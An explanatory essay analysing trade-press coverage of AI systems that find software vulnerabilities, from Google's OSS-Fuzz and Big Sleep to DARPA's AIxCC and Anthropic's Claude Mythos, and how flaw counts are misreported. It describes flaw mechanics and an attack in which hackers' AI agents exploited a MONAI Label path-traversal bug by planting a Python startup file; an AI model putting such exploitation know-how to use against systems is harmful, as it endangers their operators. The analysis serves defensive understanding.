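# Ravie Lakshmanan's reporting on AI systems that find software vulnerabilities

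## Lakshmanan, The Hacker News and the terms his reports use

Ravie Lakshmanan covers cybersecurity for The Hacker News, a trade news site. Since 2024 he has reported on AI systems that search software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to make a program do something its makers did not intend. In November 2024 he reported that Google had found 26 vulnerabilities with AI's help. Two years later he reported that attackers' AI systems had found one and used it to take over a university's server. Most of these articles relay announcements by companies or research teams, so the claims in them come from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or Amazon rather than from Lakshmanan.

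Lakshmanan has a master's degree in journalism and computer science from Columbia University, and he worked as a programmer for the IT company Infosys and for Goldman Sachs. He was later a data journalist at *Financial Planning* and a software engineer at the Indian news site Scroll.in. He also wrote about security at The Next Web (TNW), a technology news site. TNW's *All Articles By Ravie Lakshmanan* lists stories from around 2019, including one about fraudsters who faked a chief executive's voice and got a manager to transfer $243,000. He has also worked as a disinformation analyst at the firm Logically. His post at The Hacker News is current, since his byline appears there as late as 21 November 2026.

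The Hacker News, a news site, is easy to confuse with Hacker News, a separate forum run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, where programmers post and discuss links. Mohit Kumar founded the news site on 1 November 2010, according to an anniversary post it published two years later. Its *About* page describes an independent outlet with 50 million readers a year, many of whom run security for companies and government agencies. These readers want to know which product has a problem and which version fixes it, so the articles provide that information.

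### The articles and their bylines

Lakshmanan shares this beat with colleagues. Swati Khandelwal wrote The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026), and The Hacker News' *Frontier AI* (2026), an August article advising security departments, is credited only to the site. The site also sells articles and "native placements" to advertisers and invites guest posts, according to The Hacker News' *contact us* page, so bylines are worth checking where they are given. Index pages such as The Hacker News' *Anthropic*, which collects stories about that AI company, list dates and headlines without writers' names.

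The main articles on AI and vulnerability discovery follow in date order, with the writer's name after each date. Where the writer is uncertain, The Hacker News appears instead.

- 21 November 2024, Lakshmanan: *Google's AI-Powered OSS-Fuzz Tool Finds 26 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Projects*.
- 16 July 2025, The Hacker News: *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability*, on a flaw in a database engine.
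- Early November 2025, The Hacker News: Apple credits Google's Big Sleep with five flaws in WebKit, a component of the Safari browser.
- 8 April 2026, The Hacker News: *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Finds Thousands of Zero-Day Flaws Across Major Systems*.
- 15 April 2026, The Hacker News: *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber with Expanded Access for Security Teams*.
- 23 May 2026, The Hacker News: *Claude Mythos AI Finds 10,000 High-Severity Flaws in Widely Used Software*.
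- 27 June 2026, The Hacker News: *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards*.
- September 2026, The Hacker News: *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs*.
- 4 September 2026, Lakshmanan: *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests*, on a model that turns known flaws into working attacks.
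- 7 October 2026, Lakshmanan: *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, with a count of 129,000 flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing.
- 9 October 2026, Lakshmanan: *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects*.
- 5 November 2026, Lakshmanan: *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run*.
- 6 November 2026, Lakshmanan: *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws*.
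- 21 November 2026, Lakshmanan: *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software*.

The byline of the earliest article survives in a thread on the security forum MalwareTips, which reproduces its opening under Lakshmanan's name.

### The terms

The headlines use a few terms repeatedly. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software, and an exploit is code or input that makes use of it. For example, Safari is supposed to keep websites apart, so that a recipe page cannot read your email. Khandelwal's article in The Hacker News describes a vulnerability that let any website read data from other sites where the user had signed in, such as a bank. The exploit was a web page that worked after a single visit. Anthropic's model had built it in a laboratory test, and Apple had already fixed the flaw.

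Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are different tasks, and news reports can conflate them. Lakshmanan opens his report of 5 November 2026 in The Hacker News by crediting OpenAI's system with validating and patching 948 vulnerabilities in Linux. He then quotes OpenAI as reporting 1,724 reproduced vulnerabilities and 948 exploits that could each give an ordinary user "root", meaning full control of the machine. If every exploit relied on a different flaw, the 948 exploits would correspond to 948 vulnerabilities. The quoted statement doesn't show whether that was the case, and it doesn't give the number of patches.

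A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers, who have therefore had no time to fix it. Lakshmanan's article of 21 November 2026 is about one in MONAI Label, a server that research teams use to label medical scans. When someone uploads a file with an identifier, the server adds the identifier to the address of its storage folder and writes the file there, without checking that the resulting address is still inside the folder. An attacker can therefore craft an identifier that puts a file anywhere the server's account can write, and in the default setup needs no login. The Hacker News reports, citing Amazon's threat researchers, that AI agents run by suspected China-linked hackers discovered this flaw in September. The agents' exploit planted a file that the programming language Python runs at startup, then triggered a training feature that started Python.

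The maintainers of MONAI Label merged a correction into the source code on 19 October. A month later, the flaw was no longer a zero-day, but it was still dangerous to anyone running the server because there was no corrected version to install. It was not the first of its kind. In May, Google had reported the first known zero-day exploit that attackers developed with AI, as Rowe recounts in *Google Reports a First* (2026).

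A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue and consists of a year and a serial number. The MONAI Label flaw is CVE-2026-133968. Amazon, the maintainers and a hospital's IT staff can use the number to be sure they are talking about the same flaw, but it can arrive late. This one came out in the week of the article, about two months after the attack, and the maintainers' own advisory still didn't include it.

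A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores of 9.0 or more are "critical". The MONAI Label flaw scores 9.8. Reports don't always follow these ranges. In July 2025 a Hacker News headline called an SQLite vulnerability "critical", as Google had, although its score of 7.2 makes it high.

The systems that find vulnerabilities are built on large language models (LLMs), AI models that are trained on text and code and can read, explain and write both. An AI agent is an LLM that works in steps with tools, such as a code browser for looking through a project and a debugger for watching a program as it runs. For example, agents in OpenAI's Linux system picked out security-relevant parts of the code that an ordinary user can reach and looked there for suspected flaws. They then tried to reproduce each flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment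 where a crash does no harm, and kept the evidence. After that, they tried to exploit the flaw and write a patch. Human researchers reviewed the results before anything went to the maintainers.

The checking matters because an LLM can report a flaw that isn't there. A reported flaw is a true positive if checking shows it is real and a false positive if not.

Fuzzing, an older technique that doesn't need AI, tests a program by feeding it many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Someone first has to write a fuzz target, a short piece of code that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the part of the program being tested. Code that no fuzz target reaches goes untested. The AI described in the 2024 article wrote and improved these targets. Variant analysis starts from a flaw that has already been fixed and looks for similar ones still in the code, since a programmer who made a mistake once has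 probably made it again.

Coordinated disclosure means telling a program's maintainers about a flaw privately and giving them time to fix it before publication, often 90 days. Lakshmanan's article of 9 October 2026 in The Hacker News covers Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects, which departs from this practice. The scanner's reports go out without human review, so some may be false positives, and Anthropic does not intend to set a deadline for them. If a person at Anthropic later validates a report, the company may publish it 90 days after telling the maintainers it has been validated.

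The last term, the attacker-defender balance, is whether a technology helps people who break into systems more than people who protect them. Nearly everything above can serve either side. For example, the agents that broke into the university server ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for automated penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weak points. The maintainers of MONAI Label could have used Cairn to test their own code first.

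### How a report is built

Lakshmanan's WebKit report of November 2025 is typical. In the first sentence, he reports that Apple has credited Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, with finding five flaws that could crash Safari or corrupt its memory. He then lists the flaws by CVE number, giving the effect of each and Apple's remedy. CVE-2025-43429, for example, is a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. A malicious web page could use it to crash the browser, and Apple fixed it with better bounds checking.

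The Hacker News then lists the versions that contain the patches (iOS 26.1, macOS Tahoe 26.1, Safari 26.1 and so on) and the devices that can install them, down to the generation of iPad. Two short paragraphs give background on Big Sleep's origin at Google and the SQLite flaw from July. The article ends by saying that none of the five flaws was known to be under attack, but that updating is good practice anyway. A note at the end, dated 5 November, corrects nothing in the article but adds that patches for the older iOS 18.7.2 had since come out.

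The article is close to ideal for someone who manages a few hundred iPhones. They can read it in a minute, learn what to install, and use the CVE numbers to check every line against Apple's bulletins. The sourcing is also clear, since the article reports that Google "said" the SQLite flaw was at risk of exploitation and doesn't make the claim itself.

The report is much less useful for judging how good Big Sleep is. Three of the five flaws are described only as "unspecified", and none has a severity score. The report doesn't cover how Big Sleep found them, how many other possible flaws it flagged turned out not to be real, or how much Google's engineers did by hand. It includes no comment from outside researchers, and everything of substance comes from Apple, which had to fix the flaws, or Google, which has an interest in making its product look good. I would not call that a failing in a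 patch notice, but a series of such notices is not enough to assess AI.

Lakshmanan sometimes cites other sources. His article of 7 October 2026 reports Anthropic's count of 129,000 flaws, then cites Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who had examined 300 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Project Glasswing and found that attackers had used two of them. It also cites work by 1Password and Veracode on security problems that AI-written patches can introduce. From this, The Hacker News itself concludes that not every flaw an AI system finds is one an attacker could exploit. Such conclusions are uncommon in these articles and usually appear in the paragraphs connecting one company's statement to the next.

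Khandelwal's article on the Safari flaw goes further by separating what readers can verify, such as the credit that Apple and Google give Anthropic for particular fixes, from what they must take Anthropic's word for, above all how much of each exploit the model built without human help. Lakshmanan takes some of the same care in his MONAI Label report. He writes that Amazon has "moderate" confidence that the attackers had links to China, and that it believes they broke into a second university network in the same way but has not confirmed this.

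## What it means for an AI system to find a flaw

A headline that AI has found a flaw can mean that an LLM wrote test code and an ordinary fuzzer triggered a crash, or that an agent read a program's source code, suspected a mistake and built an input that proved it. Google announced one of each in November 2024. People and older tools did much of the work both times, and how much they did is the main thing to look for in such reports.

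### An LLM writes the test and a fuzzer finds the crash

OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that dates from 2016, runs fuzzers on open-source projects. In its first eight years it helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities, according to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024). Writing fuzz targets is its bottleneck, and in August 2023 Google started using an LLM to write them.

Google divides the job into five steps. A developer drafts a target, fixes whatever stops it from compiling, runs it briefly to catch obvious mistakes, runs it for longer and works out what caused any crashes, and fixes the vulnerability. The LLM handled two of these steps in 2023 and four by November 2024. To make this possible, Google gave the model more of each project in the prompt (function definitions, types, existing tests), so it had less need to invent details. Google also let the model write, test and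 revise in a loop, as a developer would.

The new targets reached untested code in 272 C and C++ projects and exposed 26 vulnerabilities, all in projects that fuzzers had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. The best known is CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on. Google thinks that the flaw was about twenty years old and that no existing human-written target could have exposed it.

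The LLM's fuzz target reached a neglected part of OpenSSL, and the fuzzer found the error, so the LLM didn't have to detect anything wrong with the library itself. People still reviewed the crashes, and Google listed removing that review as a later goal. Google also suspected that its results contained more real vulnerabilities. A developer, Viktor Dukhovni, wrote the fix.

The flaw was also minor. OpenSSL (2024) rated it "Low" because an attacker would need a program that accepts unusual elliptic-curve settings from untrusted sources, and the common protocols don't allow the problematic values. Lakshmanan's article in The Hacker News calls it "medium-severity", which fits the CVSS score of 4.3 that the article gives. He also reports that six versions of OpenSSL address the flaw. OpenSSL had told users to install those versions once they came out, and considered the flaw too minor to release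 them early.

Lakshmanan calls OSS-Fuzz an "AI-powered fuzzing tool", which could easily lead a reader to think that AI does the fuzzing. Google had used the name "AI-Powered Fuzzing" for its 2023 experiment, not for the whole service. The 26 flaws are about a quarter of one per cent of the 11,000.

The other phrase is an error because it omits the word "coverage". Lakshmanan writes that the AI-generated targets added "over 370,000 lines of new code", which sounds as if an AI had written that much software. Google wrote "370k+ lines of new code coverage", almost certainly meaning existing lines that fuzzers now run for the first time. In Google's most dramatic example, coverage of one project rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

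Coverage also has limits, because a fuzzer can run a line of code thousands of times without ever creating the conditions that make that line fail. Google's system found a new flaw in cJSON, a small data-handling library, inside a function that a human-written target was already fuzzing.

### An agent starts from an old fix

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, described a system called Project Naptime. They thought existing tests underestimated LLMs' ability to find vulnerabilities. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta, a model received a program's source code and had to reply at once with an input that would crash the program, without the chance to reason and try things out as human researchers do.

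Naptime gave the model a code browser, a debugger, a Python environment for doing calculations and building inputs, and a tool for reporting success. A separate controller then checked whether the program had crashed, so a mistaken claim of success did not count. The model could take up to 16 steps per attempt, and the researchers ran several independent attempts at each problem.

On Meta's buffer-overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1. Twenty tries with Meta's original prompt raised its score to 0.20, while with Naptime it scored 0.71 in one try and 1.00 in ten, so Naptime's tools made much more difference than the extra tries. On a harder set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76, but its score fell to 0.55 after an easy, unintended crash was removed from some of the problems. Glazunov and Brand also pointed out that a test problem always contains a bug, whereas a large part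 of real security research is working out where to look.

Big Sleep, the successor that Project Zero built with Google DeepMind, avoided that difficulty by having people choose where to look. According to Google Project Zero, the team collected recent changes ("commits") to the database engine SQLite and removed the trivial ones by hand. They then gave the agent each remaining commit's description and changed code, and asked it to look for related problems that might still be there. The team chose this method, called variant analysis, because it was an easier task for an LLM than an open-ended search.

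The successful run, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, began with a large commit about how SQLite plans certain queries. The agent's first theory was vague. The test that came with the commit failed because the agent's copy of SQLite lacked an extension, so the agent switched to `generate_series`, which produces sequences of numbers. That led it to a slightly different bug from the one it had been pursuing. The agent clearly explained the cause only after the program crashed.

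SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0 and uses −1 for the row's ID, which isn't an ordinary column. The faulty function has an array with seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, and chooses one by subtracting 1 from the column number. Columns 1, 2 and 3 therefore go to positions 0, 1 and 2. But when a query selects a row by its ID, −1 becomes −2, and the function writes to memory two positions before the start of the array.

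In Google's tests, that write damaged a pointer, a stored memory address that the function uses again moments later. The team judged the flaw likely to be exploitable. The agent's copy of SQLite included a debugging check, left out of release builds, that caught the bad number and stopped the program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day Google reported it, before it appeared in an official release.

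Fuzzers hadn't caught this simple flaw because OSS-Fuzz's version of SQLite didn't include `generate_series`, and another fuzzing setup contained a copy of the function from before the mistake. A third setup could have reached the flaw, but hardly anyone seems to use it.

Google Project Zero then tried to find the flaw with AFL, a popular fuzzer, on the same program it had given the agent, after making sure that the sample inputs contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. AFL found nothing in 150 CPU-hours, which is about six days on one processor core and a small effort by the standards of OSS-Fuzz. The team admits that AFL is also badly suited to SQL, since most of the queries it generates are ungrammatical and SQLite rejects them. The test is decent evidence that a general fuzzer would not easily find the flaw, but weak evidence about what a better fuzzer could do. Google thought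 a fuzzer built for the target would probably be "at least as effective" as Big Sleep.

The Hacker News (2024) was right to keep that caveat, since it does more than any other sentence in Google's post to stop readers from overrating the result. The article left out the AFL test, an omission that is defensible in a short news item because the 150-hour figure misleads without an explanation of why AFL struggles with SQL. But a reader who sees only the caveat might think fuzzers would have caught the flaw anyway, when the existing fuzzing setups had all missed it.

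Leaving out the starting commit was a worse choice, and one more sentence would have fixed it. The Hacker News describes an agent that navigates code, runs scripts and imitates a human researcher, so readers wouldn't guess that people had picked the places to start. Starting points matter in later work too. Big Sleep's 2025 SQLite find, CVE-2025-6965, began with a lead from Google's threat analysts, according to Google's *A summer of security*. The system in *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) also works outward from known bugs.

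### Competing systems look for planted flaws

Google chose SQLite partly because a team in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) had recently found a less serious bug in it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this contest from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and patch flaws. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025). Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 42 entrants and seven finalists in *SoK*, a study based on the finalists' code and the contest's records. Each finalist had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of LLM credits for the final, which lasted about 143 hours.

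The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs written in C and Java. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities, so that no LLM could have seen the answers in training. Some challenges covered a whole program and others only a proposed change to one. Systems earned points for an input that triggered a flaw, for a working patch, for judging whether another tool's warning was genuine, and for grouping the results that belonged to the same flaw. DARPA (2025) gave patches three times the weight of finding a flaw. Systems earned less if they submitted late or gave many wrong answers.

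DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA in one place describes it as a share of the flaws the teams identified. They patched 80% of the 54 they found. DARPA first gave the total as 70 and later corrected it, so its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* has lower percentages for the same results. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them.

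DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task. The DARPA presentation defines a task as any successful submission, including a correct verdict on someone else's warning, so $152 is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. In the final, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and LLMs, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real. That is too high for a single system, because seven teams were searching the same code, but it is closer to what a buyer would want to know. Neither number includes two years of engineers' salaries. DARPA compares its $152 with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to outside researchers, which run from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands, but a bounty normally pays for a whole vulnerability.

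Fuzzers did much of the searching. Zhang and colleagues found that five of the seven finalists combined fuzzing with LLMs that looked for flaws directly. The other two built their search around fuzzing and used LLMs for supporting tasks such as writing the fuzzer's starting inputs. Trail of Bits, which came second, used LLMs only where conventional tools fell short and avoided the most powerful reasoning models. The organisers left five projects out of the scoring because they had no fuzz targets, so someone had already written fuzz targets for every scored project, a job Google was using an LLM to do in OSS-Fuzz.

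People did their work before the start. Taesoo Kim, who led the winning Team Atlanta, says in the podcast DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) that the team found a serious problem in its own system six hours before the deadline, and that people were up at 5 a.m. fixing it.

Planted flaws might be easier to find than natural ones, but systems of this type have since found natural flaws outside the contest. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), a successor in name and design to one of the finalists, detected 36 of 40 flaws from the final. It then found 41 previously unknown flaws in 19 real projects. Maintainers have confirmed 26 of these and fixed 23.

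None of Lakshmanan's main articles on AI and vulnerabilities is about AIxCC, and The Hacker News's report on SQLite doesn't mention that the contest played a part in Google's choice of target. This gap matters because the contest's organisers could count the flaws that the systems missed, which nobody can do with ordinary software. Nine of the 63 flaws were missed by all seven systems.

### A general model works with ordinary tools

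On 5 February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Google and the AIxCC teams had built systems around their models to find such flaws. Anthropic instead put a general-purpose model in a virtual machine with the latest versions of various projects, standard utilities, debuggers and fuzzers. It gave the model no instructions on how to use the tools and no specialised knowledge about finding flaws.

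One of the projects was Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. Claude tried fuzzing it and then reading through the code, both without success. It then searched the commit history and found a commit that dealt with a security problem. Claude looked for other places that called the same function, found one that still lacked the protection added in that commit, and wrote a file that crashed Ghostscript. This was also variant analysis, but Claude found the starting commit itself, whereas Big Sleep's researchers had supplied the starting commits.

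The flaw in CGIF, a library that writes GIF images, involves the format's compression method, LZW. LZW builds a table of pixel patterns as it goes and replaces each pattern with a short code. When the table is full, the program emits a special "clear" code and starts a new one. CGIF's developers assumed that the compressed data would never be larger than the original, which is almost always true.

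Anthropic's *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026), a disclosure record for what appears to be the same flaw, gives the conditions for the overflow. For an image of P pixels, the library reserved room for P data codes, one clear code at the start and one code at the end. It left no room for the extra clear code added each time the table fills up. If the image needs D data codes and the table fills N times, the output overflows whenever D + N is greater than P. This requires an image with enough pixels to fill the table and so little repetition that almost every pixel needs its own code.

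Complete code coverage could therefore still miss the flaw. Suppose a fuzzer tries a tiny image of random dots and then a huge one with a repeating pattern. The tiny image needs one code per pixel but never fills the table, so its output just fits. The huge image fills the table and triggers the clear code, but it compresses so well that its output leaves plenty of room. Together, the two images can run every line involved and take every branch both ways without causing an overflow. Coverage-guided fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code, so after these two images, coverage would no longer guide them toward the flaw. Claude worked from how LZW behaves, so it could aim directly for an image that both fills the table and compresses poorly.

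Anthropic used both software and people to check the flaws. The team focused on memory errors because a crash, or an alert from a memory-checking tool, shows that the error is real. Claude then removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Anthropic's researchers confirmed each flaw in the first batch and wrote the patches by hand, and outside researchers helped as the number of flaws grew. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), a person validated each of the 500 flaws.

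Carlini and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 produced a proof that the CGIF flaw was real, and they single out that proof as the surprising part. But the record Anthropic made public in July lists a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, as the finder and describes the flaw as found by reading the code and "not yet dynamically reproduced". This may be a clerical mix-up. The flaw itself isn't in doubt, since the maintainer released a patch on the day Anthropic reported it, but Anthropic has given two incompatible accounts of which model did what.

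The February article in The Hacker News follows Anthropic's post closely and repeats the remark about full coverage without explaining it. It reports that "the company" validated every flaw, so readers can't tell how much of that work people did by hand. It also leaves out Claude's failed attempts on Ghostscript. The article states that the maintainers had patched the listed flaws, which was true of the source code. But Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, a post to a security mailing list two weeks later, could find only the CGIF fix in a released version. Most users of Ghostscript and OpenSC, a smart-card program, had no fix to install yet.

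Human checking soon became the slowest step. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox browser for flaws. The model reported its first memory flaw after twenty minutes. By the time three researchers had validated it and filed the report, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each crash first.

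### How much of the work the AI did

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, offer a scale for comparing such cases. It runs from A0, where the AI contributes nothing, to A5, where an agent chooses its own targets and works through many of them over long periods. At A2, the system carries out specific steps set by a person. At A3, it plans its own work, but someone prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck. At A4, it finishes the job on a given target alone. Checking the results afterwards doesn't lower the level.

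By these definitions, the LLM in OSS-Fuzz was at about A2, since Google's engineers had set the sequence of steps in advance. Big Sleep's SQLite run fits A3, because people prepared the commits. The AIxCC finalists and Opus 4.6 both look like A4, though Lbath and colleagues treat results on planted flaws as weaker evidence than results on real ones. Opus 4.6 falls short of A5 because Anthropic chose which projects it examined. Lbath and colleagues conclude from their survey of the evidence that by October 2025 agents had found, validated and patched real vulnerabilities without human intervention.

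Google's 2024 caveat is now a poor guide to what AI can do. If an expert had built a fuzzer for SQLite and tuned it for weeks, it might well have found the flaw. But by February 2026 a general model was finding serious flaws across many programs, including some that years of fuzzing had missed, without anyone having to build anything for each program. Claude Mythos then did the same on a far larger scale. The caveat's literal claim is still untested, because Anthropic compared Claude with the projects' existing fuzzing, not with new fuzzers built for each program. The caveat also matters less now, since an agent that has a fuzzer and can write fuzz targets can build the specialised fuzzer itself.

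## What the numbers of AI-found flaws count

Anthropic's search of Firefox in early 2026 could be reported as finding 112, 22 or 14 flaws, depending on what is counted. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, many unchecked because Mozilla had asked for everything in bulk. Twenty-two of the reports described vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high-severity, according to Ben Asher and colleagues.

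A reported flaw starts as a candidate, meaning only that a model has flagged a possible problem. A person then checks whether it is real, and someone other than the model judges how severe it is. Next, the finder has to disclose the flaw to the maintainers, who have to patch it, and users remain exposed until they install the patch.

The table shows these stages for Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. The May column comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and covers only flaws that the model rated high or critical. The November column comes from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) and covers every severity. Some candidates counted in a later row are missing from an earlier one, because Anthropic sends them to maintainers without checking them first.

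| Stage | 22 May 2026, severe flaws only | 2 November 2026, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Confirmed as severe | 1,094 | depends on who rates it |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 75 | 629 |
| Installed by users | not counted | not counted |

### From "thousands" to "more than 10,000"

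The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Finds Thousands of Zero-Day Flaws Across Major Systems* (2026), published on 8 April, gave the first big number for Claude Mythos in its headline. The outside checks that Anthropic had reported by then covered far fewer flaws. Security contractors had rated the severity of 198 reports and agreed with the model's ratings 89% of the time. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called this impressive but incomplete, since the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output was unknown. Most of the "thousands" were probably still unconfirmed candidates, so "finds" was too strong a word for the headline.

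On 23 May, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Project Glasswing, through which about 50 organisations use Mythos to look for flaws, had uncovered more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It then wrote, "Of these vulnerabilities, 6,202 have been classified as high- or critical-severity flaws". This can't be right, because all of the 10,000 were already high or critical, and sorting them by severity shouldn't remove nearly 4,000.

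The 10,000 and the 6,202 are separate counts. Anthropic writes that its partners together found more than 10,000 severe flaws in their own software. The 6,202 come from Anthropic's own scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it describes the severe flaws it expects to confirm there as "in addition to" the partners' finds. The mistake is easy to make because the second sentence of Anthropic's update credits the 10,000 to "we and our approximately 50 partners".

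The article's next number, 1,726 true positives, is more misleading. People had checked only 1,752 of the model's 6,202 severe findings, and 90.6% of those were real. The Hacker News left out the 1,752, so readers couldn't tell unchecked findings from false ones and might conclude that only 28% of the severe findings were real. The 1,726, like the article's 97 patches and 88 advisories, probably comes from a chart in Anthropic's update that covers all severities. For severe flaws alone, Anthropic's text gives 1,587 true positives, 75 patches and 65 advisories. The article's last figure, 1,094 flaws confirmed as severe, is correct.

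A reader of the May article would therefore underestimate the total and greatly underestimate the model's accuracy. Help Net Security, another trade site, presented the open-source scans separately and included the 1,752 figure, so a short news report can include both.

It is harder to say what stage the partners' 10,000 flaws had reached, because Anthropic gave few details, to avoid exposing flaws that the partners hadn't yet fixed. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe, and its team thought the false-positive rate was better than human testers'. Mozilla's total of 271 for Firefox 150 is more certain, since Mozilla had fixed all of them. Anthropic reports only that most partners each found hundreds.

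Anthropic also projected that if the unchecked candidates were as good as the checked ones, 62.4% of the 6,202, or nearly 3,900, would prove both real and severe. That assumption has held up fairly well on whether the flaws are real, but it is more doubtful on how severe they are. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and confirmed 94.2% as real.

### Real flaws that are less severe than the model thought

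Of the 1,587 flaws that reviewers had confirmed as real by May, about 69% kept their high or critical rating. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings about five months into the project. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Maintainers know how people use their software and which parts an attacker can reach, so their ratings deserve more weight. Any count of "severe" flaws based on the model's own ratings should probably be cut by at least a third.

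Anthropic also defines "real" generously. It counts a finding as a true positive if a security firm confirms the bug, even when someone had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. Some of these bugs are in code that attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

Garrity doubts the true-positive rate, then 91.4%, because the ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. That comparison is weaker than it looks because more than three quarters of the ledger's 2,736 entries had been reported to maintainers but not yet marked as fixed or withdrawn, and withdrawn findings made up 9% of the total. His example from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is more troubling. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in it, and curl's developer Daniel Stenberg accepted one. Three of the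 others were false positives, and one was a bug with no effect on security. Five reports are too few to outweigh thousands, but they show that a maintainer can judge a finding differently.

Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched while its ledger listed 202 as fixed. His employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat this comparison.

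### 5,087 disclosed and 629 patched

The dashboard's latest figures are from 2 November 2026. By then, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports, or 71%, so the low patch rate does not show that they were ignoring them.

Outside firms had confirmed 1,862 of the 5,087 findings before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and it warns that some may be false positives. A false report never leads to a patch, so some of the 88% that remain unpatched may not need one. The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 findings that Anthropic had not reported by this route. Maintainers already knew about some of these, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws are waiting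 to be reported because it can't keep up.

The true number of patches is probably higher than 629. Maintainers can fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, a public notice about it. Anthropic said in May that it relies on Claude to scan for the fix in those cases and is likely to miss some. Many of the reports were also new. The ledger shows flaws dated 31 October, two days before the count, that Anthropic had already disclosed. In May, Anthropic said severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched.

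The dashboard also lists 733 "advisories", the sum of 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. This total can include the same flaw more than once, because a flaw can have both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory, or even two CVE numbers. For example, a single finding in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, appears as both CVE-2026-40033 and CVE-2026-44421.

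### When someone else confirms the flaw

In November 2025, Apple credited Google's Big Sleep with finding five flaws in WebKit, each with a CVE number and a patch that users could install, The Hacker News reported. Five is far fewer than 10,000, but a reader doesn't have to trust the company that built the AI to accept these five, because Apple is responsible for the code and had no reason to exaggerate Google's success.

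The Firefox figures also include an outside judgement of severity. Mozilla, which knows the browser's other defences, rated 14 of the 22 flaws high-severity. Ben Asher and colleagues put those 14, which Anthropic found in a two-week search, at almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. The 90 reports that didn't count as vulnerabilities weren't necessarily mistakes, because an input can crash a browser without helping an attacker.

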